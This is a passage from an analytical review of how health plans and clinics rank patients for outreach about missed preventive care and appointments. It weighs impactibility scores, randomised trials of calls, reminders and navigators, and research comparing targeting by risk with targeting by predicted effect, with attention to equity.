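This is very different from sorting by likelihood of closure, but it doesn't measure the effect of contact either. DHCS says it wants to find members "most likely to benefit from proactive services and outreach", but none of the ten models estimates benefit. The underuse models rank people by something close to 1 − p0, so they may flag someone whom no phone call would help. They also count all missed care alike. In the adult physical model, a missed chlamydia test and a year without blood pressure tablets are each enough to count as underuse. In July 2025, DHCS had not yet decided how health plans would have to use the tiers.

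### Impactibility in 2008

The idea of choosing patients by their likely response is older than the present ratings. For *Impactibility Models* (2010), Lewis interviewed senior officials from 30 US organisations that built, used or appraised predictive models, including Humana, UnitedHealth Group and Kaiser Permanente. The interviews, held between January and May 2008, were mainly about programmes to keep people out of hospital. Medicare had recently had disappointing results from trials of such programmes. Almost all the interviewees brought up the same new development, predicting which high-risk patients a programme could help.

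Insurers and vendors ranked patients in very different ways. Many favoured patients with conditions such as heart failure, where good outpatient care can prevent an admission. They also commonly favoured patients with many gaps in their care, because each gap gave a nurse something definite to fix. Some tried to match the approach to the patient, for instance by working out whether to send a brochure or phone.

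Several interviewees also told Lewis that certain disease management companies excluded patients who seemed unlikely to comply, or gave them less priority. The warning signs included depression, schizophrenia, dementia, addiction, a language barrier, housing problems and being a single parent. A few said that companies might pass over people who hadn't filled all their prescriptions or had skipped follow-up visits. A missed refill could therefore raise a patient's priority at one company and lead another to exclude them. One interviewee described selecting new patients who shared traits with those a programme had managed successfully, an approach much like CitiusTech's.

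These accounts of practice are partly second-hand and come from people whom Lewis found largely through an industry conference, a mailing list and a directory of vendors. They show that companies were considering such exclusions and that some were reportedly making them, but not how often. None of the interviewees said what share of high-risk patients they regarded as beyond help, or how much efficiency they gained by leaving those patients out.

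Lewis called impactibility models an important strategy for improving health and reducing disparities, provided that organisations evaluated them carefully and had the right incentives. He thought that the models could make hospital-avoidance programmes more efficient, with "important implications for equity and access", both good and bad. Selecting patients by care gaps could help people whose own doctors were serving them badly, but selecting by signs of compliance could shut out people in deprived areas, especially where a company received the same fee for an easy patient as for a difficult one. He also wanted someone to count and describe the patients whom the models ruled out.

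### What later studies found

*Bridging the impactibility gap in population health management* (Orlowski, Snow and colleagues, 2021) covers 20 relevant studies, drawn from 1,244 records in a search of work published between 2010 and 2020. Eight of the studies used "propensity to succeed" models, which look for the traits of people who engage with a programme or do well in it. Two of the eight reported higher engagement after a programme adopted such a model. Only one gave a figure, an 11% increase in enrolment over the nine months after adoption compared with the three months before.

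This is weak evidence that anybody was better off. The reviewers took engagement to mean enrolment among the people a programme contacted, which will rise if the programme contacts people who are more willing to enrol. In the worked example, calls to group A looked successful for the same reason. Orlowski and colleagues describe comparative data on real-world outcomes as "extremely limited", and they didn't grade the quality of the studies. Programmes that instead selected patients by condition, targeting illnesses supposedly amenable to outpatient care, did not consistently reduce hospital admissions, and in some cases admissions went up.

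The most developed attempt to estimate an effect comes from North Carolina. Community Care of North Carolina served more than 1.6 million people on Medicaid, the public insurance for low-income Americans, and could give intensive help to fewer than 1% of them at a time. In *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy*, DuBard and Jackson explain how it chose whom to help.

They began with 14,839 patients whom no care manager had approached and used a regression to relate their later costs to their earlier records. They applied the result to 23,455 patients who had spoken to a care manager at least once, which gave an estimate of what each would have cost without help. The difference between that estimate and the actual cost was the apparent saving. A second regression predicted the saving from the patient's earlier record, and its output became the "Impactability Score", in dollars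 per month. Care teams gave priority to people who scored above 200. In May 2017, the state's members looked like this:

| | Score 0–199 | Score 200–499 | Score 500–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,740,530 | 12,515 | 362 |
| Any mental illness | 12.6% | 48.4% | 55.0% |
| Three or more chronic conditions | 5.8% | 38.1% | 71.6% |
| Emergency visits per 100 members in a year | 55 | 494 | 1,704 |
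| Average monthly cost | $316 | $1,322 | $5,824 |

Choosing patients by estimated effect doesn't have to mean choosing the easy ones. Mental illness, one of the reasons for exclusion that Lewis heard about, was about four times as common here among the people the score ranked first. Care managers who assessed 18,439 patients with scores above 200 found that 21% lacked transport and 14% had unstable housing.

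Over six months, care management appeared to save $5,922 per patient among the 5,000 people with the highest scores, compared with $2,748 among the 5,000 heaviest users of emergency departments and $1,650 among the 5,000 with the highest scores on a standard risk measure. These figures are probably too high, because patients were not randomly assigned to care management and DuBard and Jackson tested the score on the same patients whose costs they had used to build it, which tends to make a model look better than it is.

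The score can also miss people who have care gaps, because only members with costs to save can score high. Of the 656,579 members in the category for healthy people, 157 reached a score of 200. Someone like the bus driver, who hasn't seen a doctor for two years, costs her insurer almost nothing, however much she needs a colonoscopy.

### Calling patients "unimpactable"

The case for these models is that staff time is scarce. If a team can help only one member in a hundred, any hour it spends on someone it can't help leaves less time for someone it could. Orlowski and colleagues add that when a programme divides its resources equally among everyone above a risk threshold, it can't give the resources set aside for people who refuse to people who would accept. Doing without a model doesn't avoid the problem, because clinicians make similar guesses. In some of the reviewed studies, doctors and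 nurses considered how willing a patient was to take part, and some excluded people because of a language barrier.

Disappointing trials have led some people to call patients with the most complex lives "unimpactable" and to favour those with fewer barriers to care. The objection to this word is that it treats the result of one programme as a trait of the patient. For example, a randomised trial of the Camden Coalition's programme for high-cost patients with complex lives found no significant difference in cost. That could mean such people are beyond help, but it could equally mean they need a longer relationship with someone they trust than the programme gave them, and the trial alone isn't enough to tell which. *Intensive Care Management of a Complex Medicaid Population* (2022), by contrast, reports a randomised evaluation in which intensive care management of very costly patients was associated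 with lower medical spending.

A study from Wisconsin gives a more direct reason to treat the scores as specific to the programme and patients they were built from. In *Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events*, Smith, Yu and colleagues (2022) built a benefit score from an old case management programme for high-risk patients, in which a nurse and a social worker worked from a central office. They then used it in a new programme that placed nurses in clinics and also took moderate-risk patients. Among high-risk patients with high scores, those in the new programme had fewer hospital events than matched patients outside it. Among moderate-risk patients with equally promising scores, Smith and colleagues found no difference. If a high score can fail to carry over to a different kind of patient, a low score from the old programme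 is weak evidence of what a new one could do.

Despite this objection, the argument from scarcity mostly holds for a single list. A call centre that can only phone people is right to expect little from calling the driver's dead number again. The problem is when the insurer treats her low score as a reason to offer her nothing else. *Using an Impactability Lens to Refine Care Management Targeting*, from the US health policy organisation CHCS, avoids this by using "impactability" to cover both how patients are likely to respond and what it would take to engage them. On that reading, a low score for phone calls is a reason to try another kind of outreach.

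### Who the lists actually reach

No published evaluation of these systems seems to report contact rates by level of need. AdhereHealth gives one engagement rate for a whole cohort, and mPulse gives changes in gap closure without saying how many people it tried to reach.

DuBard and Jackson come closest, because they describe patients at each level of their score. Of the 5,000 highest scorers in their test, 3,475 had spoken to a care manager. This isn't a contact rate, because they built the sample by combining people who had all spoken to a care manager with people nobody had approached. Their figures on transport and housing come from interviews with patients who engaged, so the figures leave out anyone who never answered.

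An insurer could supply this missing information from its own call logs. For each tenth of the list, it would need to count the people its staff tried to contact and the people they spoke to, and record how long ago each person last saw a doctor.

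## Trials of targeted outreach to patients

In 2018, Cambia Health Solutions, a health insurance company in Portland, Oregon, published a trial that tested its outreach calls against a holdout group. The trial was early work on using machine learning to close care gaps.

### A ranked list with a control group

*Engagement Scoring for Care-gap Intervention Optimization* (Torkamani, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2018) divides members with open gaps into sure things, persuadables and lost causes, much as the marketers do. The goal was to find the persuadables, but the model predicts how likely a member is to close a gap after a phone call, so its "engagement score" estimates p1.

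The team trained the model on the results of earlier years' outreach and on claims records for more than 3 million people. The inputs include members' prescriptions, diagnoses, the kinds of doctor they have seen, how promptly they refill medicines and census data on their neighbourhoods. A blank in a claims record may only mean that another insurer was paying, so the team filled in blanks from the records of similar patients. The score of someone with a sparse record, like the bus driver, would therefore depend partly on other patients' records.

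The trial covered 11,158 Medicare members who were missing an annual wellness visit, a colorectal screening or a breast screening. Torkamani and colleagues assigned 10,045 of them to calls and left 1,113 uncalled. They drew both groups at random from each tenth of the score distribution so that the groups would have the same proportions of high and low scorers.

| Measure | Closed the gap, called | Closed the gap, uncalled | Difference in points |
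|---|---|---|---|
| Wellness visit | 24.8% | 20.5% | +4.3 |
| Colorectal screening | 15.4% | 12.6% | +2.8 |
| Breast screening | 20.0% | 23.7% | −3.7 |

On these figures, more than four in five of the wellness closures that followed a call would have happened without it.

Torkamani and colleagues report the breast screening result as not significant, with a p-value above 0.1, but an ordinary two-sided test on their counts gives about 0.05. The lower screening rate among called women is more likely to reflect differences between the two groups than an effect of the calls, and the paper's counts suggest such differences. Among the 9,768 members whom callers could contact, 80% had an open wellness gap, 87% a colorectal gap and 32% a breast gap. The analysis counts 100%, 100% and 62% of the uncalled group under the same measures, a difference that random assignment would hardly ever produce.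 It also counts only 3,854 called members under the wellness measure, although the paper gives 7,796 elsewhere. The paper doesn't explain either discrepancy.

If some of the 1,113 uncalled members had no wellness gap to close, the group's true closure rate was higher than 20.5%, and the calls raised closure by less than 4.3 percentage points. If the uncalled group had the same mix of gaps as the called group, its rate would be about 26%, and the calls would show no gain. The effects in the table are therefore best treated as rough estimates.

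### Where the extra closures came from

Torkamani and colleagues also compared the average scores of people who closed their gaps and people who didn't.

| Measure | Called, closed | Called, not closed | Uncalled, closed | Uncalled, not closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellness visit | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Colorectal screening | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Breast screening | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

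The score predicts who will close a care gap about as well among people who weren't called as among those who were. The team took this as a sign that the model works, since it had identified members who look after their health unprompted. They also concluded from the difference in scores that the system had "successfully selected the impactable people for outreach", but this doesn't follow, because a score that measured only p0 could produce the same table.

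The effect of calls at each level of the score would settle the matter. The trial could have estimated this, because every tenth of the score distribution had its own uncalled members, but the paper doesn't report it. The estimates would have been noisy. Each tenth had about 111 uncalled people, which gives a standard error of roughly 4 points, as large as the average effect. Even a comparison of the top half with the bottom half would have had a standard error of about 3 points. The team says that a control group would normally be 30% to 50% of the total and that it chose 10% on ethical grounds, so that more people would get calls straight away. The smaller control group left Cambia with less chance of learning which members the calls had helped.

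The published averages allow a crude estimate of the scores of members who closed a gap because of a call. For every 1,000 called members there were 248 wellness closures, with an average score of 0.57, so the closers' scores add up to 141. For every 1,000 uncalled members there were 205 closures averaging 0.59, which add up to 121. If the groups were otherwise alike, the 43 extra closures account for the difference of 20, or about 0.47 each. The average for all members was 0.52, so the calls seem to have worked slightly better on people with below-average scores. The same calculation for colorectal screening gives about 0.69 against an average of 0.53, which suggests the opposite. Neither estimate is very reliable, because rounding in the published scores can move each by 0.05 and the doubts about the groups apply here too. Cambia's data therefore don't show whether high scorers gain more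 from a call than low scorers do.

NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, reported the comparison that Cambia left out in a one-page poster, *Scheduling reminders are best aimed at those patients who are least likely*. The researchers used a model to predict how likely patients were to schedule overdue preventive care. They divided patients into quarters by this prediction and randomly assigned people in each quarter to outreach or none. Patients with an account on MyChart, an online portal, got a message there, and the rest got a phone call. Both kinds of contact increased gap closure. Phone calls had their largest effect in the quarter least likely to close a gap unaided, and the researchers advise health systems with few staff to phone those patients first, which is the reverse of Cambia's order.

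This is evidence against the guess that phone calls help patients with intermediate chances the most, at least in this one system. A short poster is weak evidence for a claim about subgroups, though. NYU Langone's *Improving Gap Closure Rates Using a Predictive Model*, which appears to be the registration of the same trial, lists 34,896 patients, so the quarters were probably large enough for a useful comparison. All of these patients already belonged to NYU's network, and people not registered with any clinic may respond differently.

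Cambia's ranking also did less harm than the order of its list suggests. In its full campaigns, Cambia calls everyone eligible who hasn't opted out, and sends a letter to anyone it can't reach after several attempts. The score affects when the call comes. Cambia also moved people with more open gaps up the list regardless of their engagement score, and trial members who weren't called could still hear from its other campaigns. But a campaign can last several months, so people low on the list may have too little time to arrange a colonoscopy before 31 December. Torkamani and colleagues suggest starting with the people who need the longest to close a gap.

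### Phoning patients expected to miss appointments

Clinics that want fewer missed appointments usually do the opposite of cream-skimming. Their models predict who won't turn up, and staff call the patients at highest predicted risk. *Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) tabulates studies of such models, including a randomised trial by Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues at MetroHealth, a safety-net health system in Cleveland. Safety-net systems care for many patients with little money or no insurance.

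MetroHealth's model estimated the probability that a patient would miss each upcoming appointment. The trial randomly assigned patients with a probability of 15% or more to either a live call from a scheduler (2,858 patients) or standard care (2,982). Patients assigned to a call missed 33% of appointments, compared with 36% under standard care. Among Black patients, the rates were 36% and 42%. The calls prevented one missed appointment for about every 33 patients assigned to them, or every 17 Black patients. The effect must therefore have been smaller among other patients, so the calls narrowed the gap in attendance between them and Black patients.

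Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023), a press release, adds that schedulers offered transport or a video visit to patients who mentioned an obstacle. It also describes the result for Black patients as a 36% reduction, but a fall from 42% to 36% is a reduction of 14%, so the final rate may have been mistaken for the change. In the release, Tarabichi says the researchers feared building a model that gave more help to patients who didn't badly need it. He also says automatic reminders miss people without reliable internet access, and that minority patients were more likely than others to pick up the phone.

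An earlier trial in Flagel's table, by Shah and colleagues, used the same 15% threshold at an academic primary care practice. Reminder calls lowered the rate of missed appointments from 29.2% to 22.8% among 2,247 patients, about twice the effect at MetroHealth.

High-risk patients may benefit more from reminders because they miss more appointments to begin with. *Optimizing Number and Timing of Appointment Reminders* (*The American Journal of Managed Care*, 2018) reports a trial at Kaiser Permanente in Colorado that compared one automated reminder with two among 54,066 patients. Overall, patients who got two reminders missed 4.4% of appointments, while those who got one missed 5.8% or 5.3%, depending on when it was sent. Among high-risk patients, the rates were 20.5% with two reminders and 25.0% or 24.2% with one. The second reminder cut missed appointments by a somewhat smaller proportion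 in the high-risk group than overall, but it prevented three to four times as many per hundred appointments. If a reminder cuts everyone's risk of missing a visit by a similar proportion, ranking patients by risk will also roughly rank them by how much the reminder helps.

*Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients* (Kavanaugh, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia, which already sent text reminders to everyone. Over four weeks in 2024, 59,994 patients whom a model had marked as high-risk were randomised to get either texts alone or texts plus an automated call that let them confirm, cancel or reschedule. Patients who got the call missed 9.6% of appointments, compared with 11.3% for those who got only texts, and completed 77.8%, compared with 75.9%. The calls reduced missed appointments most in the riskiest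 quarter of patients and raised completion most among Black patients. Penn then adopted the calls, and the higher completion rate persisted over six months and more than 244,000 patients, although that later period had no randomised control group.

Ranking by risk tends to favour disadvantaged people because the things that make patients miss visits are often signs of disadvantage. *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows* (Alananzeh, Khabaz and colleagues, 2026) studied 17,614 patients at a joint replacement clinic in Los Angeles. Patients who had missed earlier visits, had Medicaid or were out of work through disability were more likely to miss the next one. The best model could find about 60% of missed appointments by flagging the riskiest fifth of patients. The researchers didn't test any outreach.

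### How a risk score can still leave people out

MetroHealth trained its model on local data and checked before the trial that its predictions were accurate for both Black and white patients. Clinics that use a model as the vendor supplies it may get much less accurate predictions. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* (Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues, 2025) tested the first version of a model from Epic, the medical records company, on 92,457 patients at a safety-net system in Fort Worth, Texas. Given one patient who missed an appointment and one who didn't, the model assigned the higher risk to the patient who missed it only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

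The model also underestimated the risk for Black patients, whose average predicted risk was about 86% of the rate at which they missed appointments. At that ratio, a patient whose real risk was 23% would score just under 20% and get no call if the threshold were 20%. This would deny help to some of the people who gained most in Cleveland. Agovi and colleagues still found a modest benefit from using the model at thresholds between 20% and 30%, compared with calling everyone or no one, but they warn that the choice of threshold can deprive some racial and ethnic groups of calls.

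Whether an accurate risk score helps patients depends on how the clinic uses it. Clinics also use these predictions to overbook, giving two people the same slot because one of them probably won't come. If both arrive, they wait longer or get a shorter visit, so the harm falls on the people the model marked as unreliable. Flagel cites one academic health system that piloted outreach with its vendor's model and rejected overbooking on equity grounds. That model's inputs included ethnicity, religion and financial class.

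None of these trials shows that ranking patients by risk beats calling everybody, and Flagel points out that no study has directly compared targeted reminders with untargeted ones. A practice for teenagers and young adults got fairly similar results without a model. According to *Personal Phone Calls Lead to Decreased Rates of Missed Appointments*, in the year after the practice began personal calls, missed visits fell from 31.4% to 27.8% among Black patients, from 27.2% to 24.1% among Spanish speakers and from 23.1% to 20.5% among English speakers. They did not fall significantly among White patients. Because this is a before-and-after study, something other than the calls may have caused the change. Still, it suggests that part of the gain in equity at MetroHealth could come from human callers rather than from the ranking.

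*Nudging New York*, an observational study of 11 community clinics that mainly serve disadvantaged patients, found that reminders had minimal effect on missed visits. The strongest predictor was whether the patient had an assigned doctor, followed by how far ahead the clinic had booked the visit, and a clinic could change both.

The results also don't transfer directly to care gaps, because these reminder trials included only patients who had already made appointments. The bus driver has made none, so she couldn't have entered any of them. Getting someone to book preventive care is harder than reminding her about a visit she has already agreed to. *Evaluating a Large-Scale Multi-Center Outreach Program for Appointment Booking and Patient Engagement* notes that earlier trials and reviews consistently found fewer immediate bookings from preventive outreach than from more administrative outreach.

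### Help from a navigator

*Patient Navigation for Comprehensive Cancer Screening in High-Risk Patients* (2016) reports a randomised trial of patient navigation that Sanja Percac-Lima and colleagues ran in 18 primary care practices linked to Massachusetts General Hospital between April and December 2014. They used a network-wide computer system to find patients at high risk of not completing overdue tests for breast, cervical or colorectal cancer. According to The ASCO Post, the navigators spoke to patients in their own language, explained the tests, arranged transport and went with some of them to appointments.

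The trial's registration, *Improving comprehensive cancer screening among vulnerable patients using patient navigation*, lists 1,612 participants aged 21 to 75. Participants must have visited one of the practices in the past three years, so someone like the driver, who last saw a doctor two years ago, could have qualified. Usual care included reminder letters and referral to a staff member who could book the test, so the trial measured what navigators added to that.

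| Overdue screening completed | Navigation | Usual care | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 25.5% | 17.0% | 8.5 |
| Breast | 23.4% | 16.6% | 6.8 |
| Cervical | 14.4% | 8.6% | 5.8 |
| Colorectal | 13.7% | 7.0% | 6.7 |

Navigation nearly doubled colorectal screening, and for about every 12 patients assigned to a navigator, one more completed an overdue test. Percac-Lima and her colleagues suggest that offering navigators to low-income and minority patients in this way might make cancer care more equitable. This is good evidence that outreach can help people with a high predicted risk of missing care, and it comes from screening itself rather than from appointment reminders.

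The ASCO Post also reports that 32% of the patients whom navigators reached completed a test, compared with 18% of the control group. This comparison overstates the effect of navigation. People who answer the phone are probably more likely to get screened anyway, and because the trial randomised patients before anyone knew who would answer, the control group also includes people who would not have answered.

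An earlier colorectal programme, also led by Percac-Lima, provides better evidence on effects by language. *Components and effectiveness of patient navigation programmes to increase participation*, a systematic review, reports its results. At nine months, 27.4% of patients with navigators had been screened, compared with 11.9% of those with usual care. At five years, the difference was 8.9 percentage points overall, 10.8 among Latino patients and 12.4 among people who didn't speak English. Navigation seems to have helped most where language was an obstacle, as one would expect if the navigators spoke the patients' languages.

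More help doesn't automatically favour the worse-off, however. The same review includes a breast screening trial by Davis and colleagues that added support from a nurse to an educational programme. The nurse's support raised screening at six months from 50.4% to 74.3% among women with adequate literacy. Among women with limited literacy, screening was 55.2% without that support and 57.7% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ranking patients by the effect of this service would therefore send the nurse to women with adequate literacy. To address unmet need, a plan would look for a service that worked for women with limited literacy.

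Navigation also takes far more time than a phone call. In Boston, it added about 2.4 times as many colorectal screenings per patient as Cambia's calls appeared to add in its trial. The comparison is crude because the patients and the usual care were different. If the figures did carry over, a plan interested only in its closure rate would choose navigators only if each patient took less than 2.4 times as long as a call. Accompanying someone to a colonoscopy takes most of a day, so such a plan would keep phoning people. The case for navigators would then depend on which patients they help.

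### When a call costs almost nothing

In the worked example, the plan could make only 300 calls. Suppose it could also send an automated call to all 1,000 patients, with half the effect of a live call in every group. The automated calls would add 8 closures in group A, 22.5 in B and 12 in C, for a total of 42.5 closures and a benefit of 113. The best list for the closure rate, 300 live calls to B, added 45 closures and a benefit of 90. Automated calls would therefore close almost as many gaps as that list and produce more benefit, and the plan wouldn't need to know any patient's p0. Its staff could still make the 300 live calls as well.

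That depends on the automated call reaching group C. If it reaches nobody there, the benefit falls to 53, and the plan may believe it has contacted everyone because the system dialled every number. MetroHealth used live callers partly because it thought automatic reminders fail in this way. Penn's results are more encouraging, since a recorded call helped the riskiest quarter of patients most. But all of Penn's patients had booked appointments, and only 11% of the supposedly high-risk group missed them with text reminders alone, compared with 36% at MetroHealth.

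Penn also kept ranking patients by risk after calls became inexpensive. It phoned only those at high risk of missing their appointments, to avoid bothering people who would have come anyway. People have limited patience, so if a health plan calls everyone about every care gap, fewer may answer the next one.

Many obstacles to care require a person's help. Kavanaugh and colleagues surveyed 186 patients who had missed appointments, and the most common reason, given by only 22%, was not knowing about the appointment. A recorded call can tell patients about an appointment, but it can't drive them home after sedation or explain a bowel test to someone who is afraid of the result. Flagel warns that turning every high score into a task for a coordinator only moves the bottleneck, and he would reserve human attention for problems that automated messages fail to solve.

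Appointments can also run short. Reminders fill slots that clinics have already set aside, so Penn could expect 19,000 more completed visits per million slots without hiring more doctors. Screening calls, however, create new demand. If 100 more people in the driver's plan agree to a colonoscopy in November, doctors have to perform 100 more colonoscopies before the end of the year. In Percac-Lima, Ashburner and colleagues (2018), *Patient navigation for lung cancer screening among current smokers*, the navigators' work included booking patients with their primary care doctors to discuss the scan, so those doctors' time also limited the programme.

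If a plan calls everybody and gives out appointments in the order people reply, the first slots go to those with working phones and free mornings. Even without a model, this can produce much the same order as ranking patients by how likely they are to close their care gaps. The plan could reserve some slots for patients whom navigators are still trying to reach, just as it could reserve calls.

Cheap automated calls would at least show navigators where to start. Flagel argues that a failure to reply is informative, because patients without a stable phone, a settled home or fluent English are less likely to reply to messages, and a model trained only on people who reply will be inaccurate for them. The calls would show on the first evening that the driver's number no longer works. The plan would then have to decide whether to have someone look for her or help the patients who had pressed a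 key to ask for an appointment.

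## Studies that compare rules for choosing whom to contact

None of the trials of patient outreach compared two complete call lists. Researchers in other fields have compared lists using data from a single trial. If help was assigned at random, they can estimate what would have happened under any rule for choosing people by combining the outcomes of those the rule would have picked who did get help with the outcomes of those it would have passed over who didn't. A health plan with one large randomised holdout group could compare a dozen rankings this way without making another call.

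### Reminders to renew student aid

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024) applied this method to an experiment with more than 53,000 community college students in New York. The students needed to renew their federal financial aid and hadn't done so by February, so they resemble members with open care gaps. The City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural science organisation, sent a random selection extra texts and emails. Some messages said the student had not yet renewed, and others gave the opening hours of a lab where staff would help. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who renewed by the 30 June deadline from 37% to 43%, and in 2018 from 38% to 50%.

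To find out whom the reminders helped, Athey and colleagues used a causal forest, a method that estimates effects for people with particular characteristics. Their forest had 3,000 decision trees, each grown on a different random sample. Each tree splits students by facts such as age, grades and credits earned, using the splits that make the apparent effect of the reminders differ most between branches. To estimate the effect for one student, the team took the students who most often landed in the same branch as her, and subtracted the renewal rate of those without reminders from the rate of those with them.

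The team then asked what would have happened in 2017 if the university could have reminded only half of the students. They tested each rule on students whose records were not used to build it.

| Who gets reminders | Renewed by the deadline | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.5% | 0% |
| The half least likely to renew unaided | about 38.5% | under a third |
| A random half | about 40% | 50% |
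| The half with the largest effects, by causal forest | 41.2% | 68% |
| The half most likely to renew unaided | about 41.4% | about 70% |
| The half with the largest effects, by a simpler model | about 41.7% | about 75% |
| Everybody | about 43.4% | 100% |

The row for the most likely half follows from the row for the least likely half, since the two halves include all the students. Choosing the students who seemed to need reminders most worked less well than choosing students at random. Reminders raised renewal by about 4 percentage points in the half least likely to renew and by about 10 in the other half. Athey and colleagues cite a similar result from marketing. Eva Ascarza found in 2018 that a retention programme worked considerably worse when aimed at the customers most likely to leave than when aimed at those for whom its estimated effect was largest.

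Athey and colleagues conclude that students with intermediate chances should come first and those with low chances last. The evidence is stronger for putting low chances last than for putting intermediate chances first. The poor result for the least likely half comes from a direct comparison, which requires no assumptions about how effects vary. Targeting the middle instead of the top captures only about 5 percentage points more of the possible gain, and the 95% confidence interval for the simpler model runs from 67% to 84%.

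The simpler model also builds in the middle-first pattern. It predicts each student's baseline likelihood of renewing, then assumes that reminders multiply everyone's odds by the same factor. If the factor is 1.35, a student with a 5% chance rises to 6.6%, one with a 50% chance to 57.4%, and one with a 90% chance to 92.4%. Any factor close to 1 produces the largest gains near the middle. A more flexible model that estimated the shape from the data chose students almost as well, so the pattern is probably real. But the experiment gives less precise evidence for it than for the small gains among students least likely to renew.

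### How far the result carries over to care gaps

This is the strongest evidence against assuming that the hardest cases gain most from a light reminder. It also makes sorting by likelihood of closure look better than it did in the worked example, where the patients most likely to close their gaps were assumed to gain least from a call. If calls had doubled everyone's odds, group A would have gained 15 points, the same as group B, while group C would have gained fewer than 5. Group B would then have been the best list by health benefit as well as by closures.

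But some of the students were unlikely to renew their aid because they had dropped out by the time the texts went out, and the reminders helped them less. Dividing students by whether they were still enrolled separated large effects from small ones about as well as the causal forest did. Someone who has left college for good has little use for next year's aid, so a low likelihood of renewing can be a sign of low need, whereas the bus driver's low likelihood of booking a colonoscopy doesn't mean she needs one less.

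The experiment also counts every renewal equally, just as a quality measure counts every closed gap equally. If a renewal were worth about two and a half times as much to students in the half less likely to renew, reminding either half would do the same good. Students could also still renew after the deadline. A student who renewed in June instead of July because of the texts counts as a success, much like a patient who returns a stool test on 30 December instead of 3 January. Some of the apparent gain among likely renewers may therefore come from students renewing earlier, rather than from more students receiving aid.

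Athey and colleagues point out that reminders are cheap and didn't appear to discourage anyone, so targeting them is mainly useful for sparing people messages that would have little effect.

### Whether stronger help would change the order

The students got only reminders, so the experiment can't show whether an hour with an adviser would have done more for the least likely half. Athey and colleagues suggest using their estimates to find the people a programme fails to help and to design something better for them.

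NYU Langone's poster gives some reason to think that the order can change, since phone calls there most helped the quarter of patients least likely to act on their own. The Boston navigation trial is less informative on this point because it enrolled only patients at high risk of missing a screening, so it can't show whether others would have gained more.

The trials of appointment reminders are mostly consistent with the student experiment, though they seem to contradict it. In the Colorado trial, even the high-risk patients kept about 75% of their appointments, compared with about 95% for the average patient. The high-risk patients' chances of attending were therefore closer to 50%, so a reminder could raise their attendance by more.

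### Ranking by risk and by effect in five trials

Sharma and Wilder (2025), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared two rules across five randomised trials. The first, which they call risk-based targeting, picks the people with the worst predicted outcome if they get no help, and the second picks those with the largest predicted effect from help.

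| Trial | People analysed | Help given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting the Ultra Poor, India | 796 | Large one-time grant | Household spending |
| National Supported Work, US | 722 | Job training | Income |
| Sore throat after surgery | 236 | Liquorice gargle | Pain after four hours |
| Chronic headache | 401 | Acupuncture | Severity after a year |
| Project STAR, Tennessee | 3,712 | Smaller kindergarten classes | Test scores |

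In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to gain more, the reverse of the students' pattern. Job training was the exception, with about the same gain at every level of risk. A grant or a smaller class is much more help than a text message, so these results fit the idea that stronger help does more for people with poor prospects. But this evidence is weak, because the estimates were so uncertain that almost none of the upward trends were statistically significant, and because the kinds of help differ in many ways besides strength.

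Ranking people by predicted effect clearly beat ranking them by risk in only one of the five trials, Project STAR, which was the largest. It also seemed to do better in the job training trial, but the confidence intervals overlapped. In the other three trials, the two rules performed similarly. Ranking by risk tended to beat choosing at random, but the confidence intervals overlapped in all five trials. Sharma and Wilder show the sizes of these differences in charts but don't report the numbers.

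They then let the effect rule use each person's actual outcome to choose, which gave it an unfair advantage. It won every trial by a wide margin. They take this as a measure of what better data could achieve, but it probably overstates the possible improvement. A treated child who happened to have a good day on the test looks like a child who gained a lot from a small class. The rule selects him because of his high score, and the evaluation then counts that same score in the rule's favor. Some of the advantage would appear even if every child had gained equally.

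### How much extra weight the worst-off would need

A plan might accept fewer closures in total if more of them went to the people who were worst off. Sharma and Wilder calculated how strong this preference would have to be before risk-based targeting came out ahead. They gave each person a weight of

w = exp(α × r), scaled so that the weights average 1,

where r is the person's rank by risk, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If α is 0, everyone counts equally. The ratio between the weight of someone three-quarters of the way up the ranking and that of someone a quarter of the way up is exp(α/2), so an α of 3 makes the first person's gain count about 4.5 times as much as the second's. They stopped looking once this ratio reached 100.

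They also deleted between 5% and 40% of the records selectively, starting among treated people with those who had done especially well. This imitated the bias in data from programmes that don't assign help at random. With 5% deleted and no foresight, these were the ratios needed to make risk-based targeting the better rule:

| Trial | Ratio needed |
|---|---|
| Targeting the Ultra Poor | 1 (equal weights are enough) |
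| Sore throat | 1 (equal weights are enough) |
| Headache | about 6 |
| Project STAR | about 12 |
| Job training | more than 100 |

Sharma and Wilder conclude that where ranking by effect works at all, only a fairly extreme preference for the worst-off would justify ranking by risk instead. But their ratios are less stable than this conclusion suggests. For job training, the ratio starts above 100, falls to 1 when they delete 25% of the records, and returns to more than 100 at 35%. In Project STAR, it drops from about 12 to about 2 as they delete more records. Because the samples are so small, the ratios are more useful for identifying trials where one ranking clearly did better than for estimating how strong the preference would have to be.

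A ratio of 4.5 may also be less extreme for outreach than for these trials. People value the trials' outcomes, such as income or freedom from pain, in their own right, so any extra weight expresses a preference about who should gain. Closing a care gap is a step towards health, and some closures prevent more illness than others, so part of the extra weight would reflect that difference.

None of the five trials tested outreach, and the researchers had already found everyone in them. Sharma and Wilder identify a lack of data as the main obstacle to ranking by effect. A large insurer has an advantage here, because its contracts can hold far more people than any of these trials. They also found that when the effect rule had foresight and everyone counted equally, it did at least as well as the risk rule, even with badly biased records. That might encourage a plan that has years of call logs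 but no holdout group. But without foresight, three of the trials had too little signal for bias to make the effect rule any worse.

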